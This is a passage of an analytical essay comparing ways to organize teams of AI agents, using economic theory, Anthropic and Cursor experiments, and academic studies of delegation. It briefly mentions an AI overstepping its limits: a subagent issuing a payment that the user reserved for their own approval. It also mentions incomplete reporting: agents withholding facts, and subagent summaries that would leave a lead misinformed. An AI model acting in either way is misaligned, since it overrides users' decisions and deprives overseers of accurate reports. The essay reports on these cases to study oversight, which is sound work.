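A lead loses real authority when it takes on more subagents, because it has less time to check each one, and when decisions are urgent. Aghion and Tirole argue that some overload is useful in work where nobody knows the best option in advance, because it assures subordinates that the boss won't interfere too often. When everyone knows which actions are wrong, as with embezzlement, closer checking improves behaviour. A subagent that issues a payment the user has reserved for their own approval is doing something known to be wrong, so overloading the lead has no such benefit there.

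Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often a boss overrules subordinates, while allowing for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. A builder can test this more directly by planting known faults in subagents' reports and counting how many the lead agent catches.

### Agents that organize themselves

In one experiment from its August 2026 study, Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and decided for themselves where to look. A separate agent made the final decision on whether each finding was new and valid. The researchers compared this group with independent agents that were each assigned a section of code.

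With Mythos Preview, the self-organizing group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The independent agents had to search within the core code, and about half of the group's findings came from outside it. Within the core code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Much of the group's advantage therefore seems to come from its freedom to look elsewhere rather than from searching any one place better.

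In this task, one agent's missed flaw doesn't spoil another's work, so matching hardly matters. It matters much more when agents build one product. Anthropic therefore had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based open-world fantasy game that people could play in a browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. The researchers tried three prompts. In one, they told the agents to form teams. In another, they specified the types of team, such as programming, artistic direction and play-testing. In the third, they made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

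The choice of prompt made little difference. All three led to bad games that ran too fast for a person to follow and had confusing interfaces. This is only weak evidence that hierarchy doesn't matter, because it's impossible to tell whether a better organization helps if no group can design a playable game.

The researchers also measured how the agents worked together. Their first measure was the share of pull requests that the group merged by the end. A pull request is a proposed change to the shared code, and an unmerged one is usually wasted work. The second was code sharing. For each file an agent worked on, the researchers calculated the proportion that other agents had written. They then averaged these proportions, giving more weight to files in which the agent had written more. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another. Its score is

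0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

The score is low because the agent mostly worked on a file of its own. An agent that wrote only 10% of every file it touched would score 0.9.

Agents on the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but merged few of their changes, and the merged share fell steeply as groups grew. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they closed only a small share. Many changes conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because the typical agent edited hardly any files that other agents had written. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merged share with relatively high code sharing.

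Giving each agent separate files is often sensible, and Anthropic's guide to agent teams recommends it. But an agent that never edits a colleague's file can't repair a fault there, so a high merged share may hide the kind of neglect that the sepsis teams showed. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists repeating existing code instead of merging it as a problem users may notice when that model writes code. The cause could be the same reluctance to edit others' work, though an agent may also repeat code because it never found the original.

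The published figures for merging and sharing show a large difference between models. But they average the three prompts together, so they can't show whether a chief executive made the agents share more code or merge more of their changes.

In another experiment in the study, four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire, and then voted. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

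This supports letting one agent decide, provided it has all the facts. The single agent received them directly, whereas a lead has to get them from its subagents. In the groups, agents either didn't share facts that the others lacked or didn't press them once the others seemed to agree. A subagent that does the same in its summary would leave the lead as badly informed as the voters.

### Whether to delegate at all

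Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using the same amount of computation for each. Agents work through a lead in a centralized team, communicate as peers in a decentralized team, and do both in a hybrid team. The members of an independent team don't communicate at all. The researchers tested 260 combinations of design, model and task, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

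Kim and colleagues found that the best design depended on the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a centralized team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On web browsing, where agents can explore in different directions, a decentralized team scored 9.2% higher. On a planning task in which each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. They explain that a team uses part of a fixed budget for communication, which leaves each agent less for the work.

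A lead also helped contain errors. By the researchers' measure, independent teams amplified individual agents' mistakes 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times in centralized teams, where the lead checked results before combining them. Independent agents never see one another's work, so this comparison shows the value of any check as much as the value of a lead. However, Kim and colleagues also report that, in general, designs without a central check tended to pass on more errors.

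A statistical model built from these results correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the combinations held back for testing. It explained only about 37% of the variation in scores, so it is better at ranking designs than at predicting how well they will do. In the model, adding agents tends to lower the score once a single agent already gets more than 45% of a task right. Stronger AI models will pass that mark on more tasks. But builders shouldn't treat 45% as a fixed limit, because Moonshot's swarm improved on a single agent that was already above it on web research. That may be because the swarm's lead had trained for the job or because the swarm used more computing.

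In a smaller study, *At Equal Inference Cost*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) tested whether separate roles are worth the computation they use. They built a team with a planner that sets sub-goals, an executor that acts and a critic that suggests corrections, all using the same small model (7 billion parameters). Automatic searches then improved the prompts for the team and for a single executor, with the same limit on model calls for each search.

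On 134 simulated household tasks, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. The finished team made 32.2 calls per task, and the single agent made 18.0. The search had improved only the executor's prompt and left the planner's and critic's prompts empty. The default planner and critic still produced output, but the critic never changed what the executor did. On a shopping task, the team did somewhat worse than the single agent, though this too could be chance.

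The title describes the inference cost as equal, but the researchers equalized the cost of improving the prompts. The finished team was still more expensive to run, which makes the result less favourable to it. But 134 tasks are too few to rule out a benefit of several percentage points. The team also had little to gain from delegation, because its members took turns on one sequence of actions instead of working in parallel, and a planner on the same small model had no special knowledge to add. The result is a reason not to add a planner and a critic by habit, but it is little evidence about a lead with hundreds of subagents.

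### What two builders changed

Builders of very large agent teams report that organization matters more than it did in these experiments. One of them is Cursor, a programming-tool company that used hundreds of agents to build a web browser (Fortune, 2026). According to Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Cursor began without a hierarchy. All the agents had equal status and chose their own tasks from a shared file, with a lock to keep two agents from taking the same task. Agents held the locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents ended up working about as fast as two or three.

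Cursor then removed the locks and rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This worked more reliably, but the agents made small, safe changes and avoided difficult tasks, and none took responsibility for a complete feature. This resembles the diffusion of responsibility in the sepsis teams.

In Cursor's next design, planners explore the code, create tasks, and can appoint sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker takes one task and finishes it without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue. In this design, the agents worked on the browser for almost a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Cursor's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a later version in which a root planner delegates to sub-planners and workers.

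Cursor didn't centralize every decision, however. It had given one role the job of checking quality and resolving conflicts between workers' changes, but removed the role because work piled up there. The workers could already resolve the conflicts themselves. Leaving task choice to planners and conflicts to workers fits the economic theory fairly well. Choosing tasks requires a view of the whole project, which a planner has, and a worker that has just written some code usually knows best how to reconcile it with another worker's.

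*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a change in the opposite direction at Anthropic, from a detailed system for organizing work to a simple hierarchy. The task was to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

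In Anthropic's first attempts at the proof, agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The company then used a platform called Prove2Me, which kept a map linking each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Any agent could split a statement, and the map showed which statements were ready to prove. Each statement had its own file, so agents didn't have to edit the same one. Dozens of agents using this platform, with a researcher directing them, finished the proof in September 2026 after 11 days.

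For the November experiment, Anthropic removed the platform and the researcher's direction. It made one agent the lead and told it to split the work among 999 helpers. The helpers were to expect assignments from the lead and ask it about anything unclear. The agents claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work in a database they all shared. Each agent had its own copy of the code and submitted its proofs to a shared version, where an automatic grader checked them. The team finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as in September, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

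| | Earlier arrangement | Later arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Agents choose their own tasks | Planners create tasks, and workers complete them and resolve conflicts |
| Anthropic | Any agent can split a statement, and a researcher directs the work | A lead splits and assigns the work, and helpers record it in a shared database |

Both accounts establish that a large hierarchy can finish a demanding project. Lin's description of the failed locks is also fairly convincing, because the company could see agents waiting and trace the delay to its cause. But neither company ran a control group, so it is much harder to know how much of the later success came from the hierarchy.

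Cursor changed the roles and the prompts, and chose different models for different roles. Lin thinks the prompts mattered more than either the models or the software around them. In November, Anthropic used a newer model, far more agents, and 47 smaller results that the September team had already proved. Any of these differences could account for part of the improvement. Both companies sell agents, so they have a reason to publish their successes, although Lin reports failures that a purely promotional account would probably have left out.

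The accounts also seem to conflict with Anthropic's game experiment, where appointing a chief executive changed little. This may be because Cursor built its roles into the system, while the game's chief executive role was set up only by a prompt, though the team in the November proof succeeded with a hierarchy that also came from a prompt.

The nature of the task may be a better explanation. Once the agents have agreed on the exact wording of a statement, a helper can prove it in any way without affecting the others. In the economic model's terms, agreeing on the statement ensures that the parts match, so the helper can adapt to its own conditions. The computer also checks each proof, so the lead can rely on a helper's result without reading it. A fantasy game has neither advantage, because nobody can fully specify beforehand how its parts must fit together, and no program can verify that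 it is fun.

Anthropic could test how much the lead contributed by repeating the proof with the same model, starting material and token budget, but no lead. The helpers would split the statements themselves and claim them from the database. If they finished just as quickly, the team's coordination would be due mostly to the database and the proof checker.
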